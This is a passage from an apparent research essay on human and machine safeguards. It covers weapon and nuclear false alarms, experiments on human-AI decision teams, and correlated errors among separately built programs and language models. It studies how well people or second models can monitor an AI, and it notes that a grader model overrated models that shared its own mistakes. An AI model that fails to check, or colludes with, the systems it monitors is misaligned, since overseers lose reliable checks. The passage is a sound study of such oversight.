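After the accident, the army kept the batteries on standby. On 2 April one of them reported an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. A person was again involved, but the operator switched the battery to "ready" either not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. It fired at once and hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

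Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets in the war, and two of those engagements (18%) killed friendly aircrew. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so roughly one in 20,000 ended in such a loss. The rate per sortie is closer to a pilot's risk on one flight, but the rate per engagement is a better measure of how far to trust a decision to fire.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data.

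A program that read the altitude correctly would not have made that error, but it might still have fired, since the aircraft was approaching a ship in combat and didn't answer the ship's warnings. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had watched the same aircraft and judged it wasn't a threat. His judgement was better, but it made no difference because nobody needed his agreement before firing.

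A strike during the 2026 war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the role of AI is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the targeting system Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

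### One mistake or thousands

Scharre thinks people should stay in control of weapons, even though people make mistakes, because a person usually makes one mistake at a time. He measures a weapon's danger by its "damage potential", the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until someone corrects the failure. This depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how quickly someone can intervene.

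He compares weapons that could all use the same software to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a flying bomb that searches for its own target, can stay in the air for over two and a half hours and may find many more wrong targets, but it can hit only one. A drone that chose its own targets and carried several missiles could repeat the same error until it had fired them all. A person who had to approve each shot could stop the drone after its first mistake.

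Identical weapons make this much worse, because they share the same flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of 200 drones carries four missiles each. When a person approves every shot, a software fault appears once a year and causes two wrong strikes before someone stops it, which makes 20 in a decade. Without approval, better software reduces the faults to one every ten years, but in the worst case every drone fires all its missiles, causing 800 wrong strikes. A real fault would rarely affect every drone at once, but the fleet without approval would still do worse if its one fault caused more than 20 wrong strikes.

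An incident in the mid-1970s supports Scharre's view that people vary more than machines. A malfunction sent a false order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. Thirty copies of a program that obeyed any correctly formatted order would all have gone on alert.

Variety helps less if one wrong decision can cause a disaster, so higher command centres have to be able to stop the one that gets it wrong.

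Scharre also overstates how independent people are. He writes that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, but soldiers go through the same training, follow the same orders and look at the same screens. If the Patriot crews had all learned to accept the computer's identification, they could all have repeated its error. The stronger part of his argument is that someone could still order them to stop. He credits people with preventing further Patriot shootdowns, which is plausible, but there is no comparable war with automatic batteries to test this against.

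This protection depends on people having enough time to judge each target. An attack by many missiles at once, like the flash crash, can move too fast for that, and Scharre accepts that people may add little in such cases. He also points out that a regulator can halt trading in a market, but nobody can halt a war in the same way.

Scharre prefers systems in which people and machines each do what they do best. He gives the example of chess, where a person working with a program used to beat the program alone, but people now add very little to the best programs. A better example is C-RAM, which protects bases by shooting down rockets and mortar rounds. The computer tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire near them, and a person checks each target before the system fires. These safeguards complement each other because the computer is better at tracking aircraft, while the person may notice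 something the system's designers didn't expect.

### When safeguards cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued against relying on extra checkers to make a system safer, both in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of accidents with American nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Backups can fail from the same cause as the thing they protect. They can also hide faults, because a system with spares keeps working while its parts break down. People may take more risks when they feel protected, or check less carefully because they assume someone else will.

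A safeguard can even cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling near the Thule radar station in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. Sagan worried that if the crash had destroyed the station, the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it would have disappeared together, which could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

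The alarms of June 1980 fit the argument just as well. NORAD constantly sent test messages to guard against a broken line, and a faulty chip altered those messages so that they indicated an attack.

A simple calculation shows why adding safeguards can eventually make things worse. Suppose that each safeguard misses a danger 10% of the time, independently of the others, and has a 0.2% chance of causing an accident itself. Ignoring the small chance of both, the risks are:

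| Safeguards | All of them miss the danger | One of them causes an accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.81% |

The third safeguard still helps, but the fourth does more harm than good. If the errors were correlated, the benefits would shrink sooner, as in the formula for two checkers.

Sagan's argument is a good reason to check what a new safeguard has in common with the old ones, but not to rely on only one. The American officers recognised the false alarms because they had redundant sensors of different kinds. The Soviet Union seems to have drawn a similar lesson from 1983. Forden and colleagues report that the following year it apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It could then see the American missile fields from two very different angles, so the same reflection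 could no longer cause a false detection from both.

### Human control of nuclear launch

By late 2026, several nuclear powers had said publicly that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States committed to this in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France have made similar commitments. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision, in the first such joint statement by the United States and China.

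In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It called on nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems would stay under human control and would not start a nuclear attack on their own. The United States and Russia voted against it. Neither the resolution nor the statement by Biden and Xi is legally binding or includes a way to check compliance.

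These commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Even the Soviet Union seems to have avoided such a machine. It built a backup command system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", to send launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Podvig writes that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the idea lacked support and the system never operated that way.

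Human control of the final decision is a much weaker safeguard if the person has only a few minutes and one source of information. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be partly a bluff and that Russia probably still prefers to wait. But a president who launched on such a warning would be in much the same position as the Patriot operator, approving an answer that a machine had produced.

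Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that using AI to process warnings faster could give leaders more time to decide, but could also make the system harder to understand and encourage leaders to defer to it. They expect the riskiest uses in countries that fear losing the ability to strike back. Those countries also have the least time for a person to question a warning. A promise to wait for confirmation from a second, physically different kind of sensor would protect against more of the known false alarms than a promise that a human will launch the weapons.

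## Experiments on people and AI deciding together

There have been too few nuclear false alarms to show how often people fail to catch a machine's mistake. Experiments can measure this much better, because researchers can give the same cases to people, to an AI, and to people who see the AI's answers. Hundreds of these experiments suggest that people usually make better decisions with an AI's help, but that when the AI is better than the person, the two together tend to decide worse than the AI alone.

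### What the pooled experiments found

The largest summary is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. This puts minutes, percentages and quality ratings on one scale.

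People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If people alone averaged 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would average about 75.

Only 171 of the results, less than 10%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the pair scored 0.35 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (interval −0.52 to −0.18). If the better one averaged 80 on the same test, the pair would average 76.5. The 0.35 gap matters more than the first figure for choosing between a hybrid and a fully automated system. The first figure is a good reason to give people AI, but it doesn't show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

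*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a similar pattern. Human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two. When people were better than the AI, the pairs scored 0.46 higher than people alone. When the AI was better, the pairs scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

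The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Both findings are discouraging for hybrid safety systems, because safety work consists largely of decisions and AI keeps improving.

In the 2026 analysis, pairs also did better on both measures when they divided the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, and people recruited through online task sites gained less than others. The researchers treat these patterns as exploratory because the factors overlap and the analysis did not correct for testing so many of them.

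The −0.35 average probably overstates the loss a little. The baseline is the score of the person or the AI, whichever was higher in that experiment, so luck can raise it when the two are close. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20, which is still clearly a loss. Results also vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular use.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 83 to 90% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. These checks are small, but a serious error is less likely because the result matches the 2024 one, which is based on an almost entirely different set of papers.

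A bigger limitation is that most of these experiments did not test safety tasks. They cover education, software, creative work and office productivity as well as medicine, and they measure speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. They report average performance on routine cases, so they are evidence about individual safety rather than systemic safety or recovery. Still, the pattern appears in tasks closer to safety. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, as a passport officer does. People with AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of these experiments.

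### Choosing when the two disagree

Suppose the person from the earlier example, who is wrong in 10% of cases, and the machine, which is wrong in 5%, have to answer yes-or-no questions together. Someone has to choose between their answers only when they disagree. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation (ρ) of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,550 | 8,746 |
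| Only the machine right | 950 | 754 |
| Only the person right | 450 | 254 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 246 |
| Disagreements the pair must settle correctly to beat the machine | more than 68% | more than 75% |

If their errors are independent, the person and the machine disagree in 1,400 cases. The machine alone makes 500 errors, including 50 where the person is also wrong, which the pair can't avoid. To do better than the machine, the pair must therefore get fewer than 450 of the 1,400 disagreements wrong, which means choosing correctly more than about 68% of the time. Always siding with the machine would get exactly 450 wrong, so the person improves the result only by knowing when to overrule it.

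If the person settled disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair would make 750 errors, fewer than the person's 1,000 but more than the machine's 500. The meta-analyses found the same ordering. People who can't tell very well which disagreements they are right about can produce this result without being foolish or careless.

A more accurate machine is also harder for the pair to match. If the machine erred on only 1% of cases and the errors were still independent, the pair would have to settle about 92% of disagreements correctly.

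*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the machine is more accurate than the person and the pair keeps every answer on which both agree, the pair is more accurate than the machine alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it.

They then examined seven sets of data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. In four sets, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, with or without its help. When radiologists reading knee scans in one of these sets kept their own diagnosis over the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. In the other three sets, the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and their final decisions were more accurate than either. Specialists judging videos of bowel lesions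 overruled the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI. Five of the seven sets used a simulated AI, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

An experiment with medical trainees shows that people can lower accuracy by overruling an AI even when they have some idea of when to distrust it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, had 336 novices decide whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. The AI was right on 25 of them. Novices who saw its answers overruled it on 67% of the scans it got wrong and only 23% of those it got right. But because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, the average novice made about 3.3 good overrulings and 5.7 bad ones. These novices scored 75.5%, compared with 67.8% for novices without AI and 83.3% for the AI alone.

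Some novices had also studied examples with the AI's annotations during training. They averaged about 3.9 bad overrulings and scored 81.3%. Simulated committees of three such novices, deciding by majority vote, scored 88.8%, higher than the AI. The comparison with the AI is rough because there were only 30 scans, but it suggests that several people's judgements can improve on the AI's even when one person's can't.

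People who are better at a task also seem to be better at judging when the AI is wrong. In a study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 analysis, participants spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying birds, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. This fits the clinical data, and it suggests that people may struggle to supervise a machine that is much better than they are at the task.

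### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The calculation above assumes that the person forms an opinion before seeing the machine's. In practice, people often see the machine's answer first, which makes automation bias more likely.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists' accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20 and 45% when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from good advice improving accuracy. Still, a radiologist who is right on fewer than half of the cases the machine gets wrong is a weak safeguard against its errors.

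Experience protected readers better in another study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

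Warning people about the problem doesn't seem to be enough. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors with 20 hours of AI training were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave them wrong recommendations.

Bad advice can also change what people do even when they assess the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes put a breast image in the correct risk category even though the AI's estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI, which a hospital would miss if it checked only the risk categories.

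People can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have missed much of the help it could offer. Telling people to trust AI less would reduce errors from relying on it too much but increase errors from relying on it too little.

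A better AI may make the person less careful, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined job applications less closely and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Combining answers without anyone choosing

The results look much better when people and AI answer separately and a formula combines their answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with lists from five language models, across 2,133 written medical cases. The formula scored each diagnosis by its rank on each list and by how accurate the source of that list had been on other cases.

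Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding one doctor's answers improved every model's results because the doctors made different mistakes. When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, a doctor had included it 30 to 38% of the time. The models' answers were more similar to each other than to the doctors' answers, especially when the models were wrong, so adding a doctor brought more variety than adding another model would have.

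A formula that combines a doctor's and a model's answers can pick out the right one more easily when the question is open-ended. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers are always identical. But a diagnosis can be any of tens of thousands of disorders, so a doctor and a model that are both wrong will often name different ones, while two correct answers match. Correct diagnoses therefore gain points faster than wrong ones, and nobody has to know when to overrule the model.

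The method may help less in a hospital than it did in the study. The cases came from a teaching platform that probably left out many simple ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound. They also used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models now outperform, and the best model they tested gained least from the doctors.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a newer study, found more overlap between AI and doctors' errors. Five AI systems all gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight of 150 primary care cases, and in seven of those eight, every doctor who answered was wrong too. Cases that all five systems get wrong are likely to be unusually hard, and there were only eight, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result. But as AI improves, the cases it still gets wrong may increasingly be ones that doctors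 also get wrong.

### Breast cancer screening

The best real-world evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, while the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, found 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

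Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was not much worse, which it did.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI sorted mammograms by risk, sending some to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious spots. A radiologist still read every image, but the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The trial is strong evidence that this hybrid is better than two radiologists. Because neither group used AI alone, it can't show whether the remaining radiologists made the AI safer. It also can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks.

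Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0 to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). This hints that adding a radiologist to the AI helped find more cancers, but the intervals overlap. Finding more cancers is also a clear improvement only if false alarms don't rise too much.

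The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives a different reason to keep people involved. It evaluated Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the AI flags a mammogram. If hospitals had relied on the AI alone with the old setting, the same error could have affected patients at many sites. Someone has to watch for such changes, but they don't need to read every image.

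### Arrangements that work better

When the person and the machine do different parts of the work, they avoid most disagreements. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned separate parts in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, too uncertain to mean much, but the larger 2026 analysis also links division of labour with better results. The Swedish trial is a practical example, with the AI sorting cases by where a second radiologist is most useful. Dividing the work may, however, leave the machine's part unchecked.

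Judging before seeing the AI's advice reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, because people must still decide what to do when they disagree with the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images first and then saw the AI's opinion. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). Clinicians also judged first in all seven of Campagner's datasets, but in four of them, clinicians using the AI still performed worse than the AI alone.

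Amoei and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to another clinician with an independent view. In the example of 10,000 cases, this would mean 1,400 extra judgements. If the new clinician erred on 20% of these harder cases, there would be 330 errors in total, well below the machine's 500. If the first clinician's errors and the machine's had a correlation of 0.3, there would be about 448, a much smaller improvement for 1,008 extra judgements. The method is most attractive where a second opinion is cheap and there is time to get one, so it suits cancer screening better than missile defence.

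The machine has to answer independently too. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the model answered after the doctor, but in only 3% when it answered first.

AI can also act as a second check on a person. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this approach in ScreenTrustCAD, where two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. With this design, disagreement leads to a closer look, and the AI can't lead anyone to dismiss a cancer they had already noticed.

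*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that having an AI also check for hazards helps most when people perform worst. In its example, a tired person on a night shift notices 50% of hazards and an AI notices 70%. If their errors are independent and the person acts on every alarm, together they miss 15% of hazards.

Letting either the human or the AI raise an alarm finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. In the British study, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, figures that are low partly because the researchers followed women for 39 months. If their errors were independent, the two together would find about 74%. But they would also flag about 10% of healthy women, compared with 5 or 6% for either alone, so someone would have to sort the real alarms from the false ones. The actual gain in detection would be smaller, because some cancers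 are hard for both to see.

Feedback may help people learn when to overrule an AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included any conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained itself and participants got this feedback, the pair tended to beat the better of the two working alone by about 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, the pair fell short by 0.31.

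The positive estimate is uncertain, and no experiment in the set varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain it. Useful feedback is also hard to provide in safety work. For example, a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for two years.

A hospital could test whether its doctors and its AI make different mistakes before relying on them as two safeguards. Amoei and colleagues propose recording the answers of both on the same cases. In their example of 1,000 cases, doctors err on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation between their errors is only 0.1.

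They suggest rejecting a pair whose overlap is more than 1.2 times the expected level, and using enough cases to be confident of the result. That confidence is hard to reach when shared errors are rare. At these error rates, even a pair with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

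## Whether separately built programs make the same mistakes

If people are often bad at deciding when to overrule an AI, a second machine might check its output instead. The second machine would be cheaper than a doctor and wouldn't be affected by boredom. But it can catch the first machine's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Engineers were studying this problem in software long before language models existed.

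### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

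Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

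Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because of rounding. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

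Hard inputs can make programs fail together even if the programmers never influence each other. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, but two versions fail together once in 10,000, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

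Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing catches ordinary slips more easily than shared misunderstandings, so the faults that survive are more likely to be shared ones. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

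Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test, including more experiments of this kind, could establish that separately built programs fail independently at the reliability the most critical software needs. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

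### The same task for AI coding tools

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding tools in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million new inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

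Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large if the triangle they form has an angle above 90 degrees. The mistake occurred with tools from different companies and in all three programming languages.

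Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the failures had been independent, the average would have fallen to about 0.3. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is good evidence that voting protects against picking a bad program, but much weaker evidence that voting can make good programs extremely reliable.

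*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language made little difference, and changing the instructions made hardly any.

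The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept. A backup is most useful for unusual inputs like these.

### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a much larger scale, using hundreds of models' answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

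| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the models' differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

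Comparing the models with random guessing makes them look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors. On HuggingFace, a shared company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture raised it by another 7.6. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on HuggingFace.

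More accurate models tend to share more errors, which makes it harder to use one model to check another, since people would naturally choose two of the best. The tests may cause part of this overlap. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company. This happened because the grader marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

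Shared errors can also be unfair. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since every employer was offering the same job. But a good applicant whom the models rank too low gains little by applying to more employers.

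### Why models fail together and how to predict it

Models may share errors because they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens. Suppose a group makes up one person in 1,000. A training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then misjudge the group in the same way. Training ten more models on the same data wouldn't help. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

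Retraining a model on the same data can help if the error came from randomness in training. A company that buys several versions of a model therefore needs to know whether they differ in their data or only in their random starting points.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a way to find models that fail differently without seeing that data would be useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) tested one method on 38 models. The researchers collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program, which can store two texts together in less space if they share patterns than if they are unrelated. They then removed the part of the result that came only from using the same characters equally often.

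Models whose texts shared fewer patterns were less likely to make the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared mistakes averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after accounting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared mistakes in an analysis that accounted only for accuracy.

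A correlation of −0.22 is weak, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a group of models chosen this way makes better decisions. For now, the method is better suited to shortlisting models than to certifying that two are independent. A buyer should still test the shortlisted models on its own cases.

### Whether people make different mistakes

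Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study that compared the errors shared by commercial AI systems with those shared by people. Researchers tested nine systems, three each for text, images and speech, on 1.7 million examples. In every setting, the three systems were all correct or all wrong more often than expected. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly.

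The researchers then compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, all three models were right or all three were wrong more often than expected, while on light skin this happened slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. Too few training images of darker skin would explain the models' pattern, but the study didn't establish the cause.

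This is a good reason to doubt that a second or third model would protect patients with darker skin. It is weaker evidence for relying on dermatologists, because the comparison included only two and didn't test whether they caught the cases that all three models missed. The earlier study of written medical cases is better evidence on that point, because doctors often listed a correct diagnosis that a model had left out.

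### When people consult the same models

People stop being an independent check if they get their opinions from the models. In the earlier example, the person errs in 10% of cases and the machine in 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 50 of 10,000 cases. If the person copies the machine in a random half of cases, both are wrong in 275. The person's own error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, so a manager who looked only at the person's accuracy would think the checking had improved.

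Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect among people who predict world events on the website Metaculus. He first asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Averaging n forecasts with correlation ρ reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones, so these three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro puts it at 1.3.)

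Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical, although neither has made a mistake. The figure of 0.77 therefore exaggerates how much the models share bad judgement.

Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, he found no clear sign that the models had influenced people: he estimated that people moved 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

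This was a weak test. Spiro calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, with an average squared error about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy one. The test covered only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three models existed. The experiments with radiologists are better evidence of what happens when people see a model's answer.

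Spiro's results suggest that people may share a model's errors without consulting it. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to be confident in this result, but it is plausible because models learn from what people write.

### Teams of AI agents

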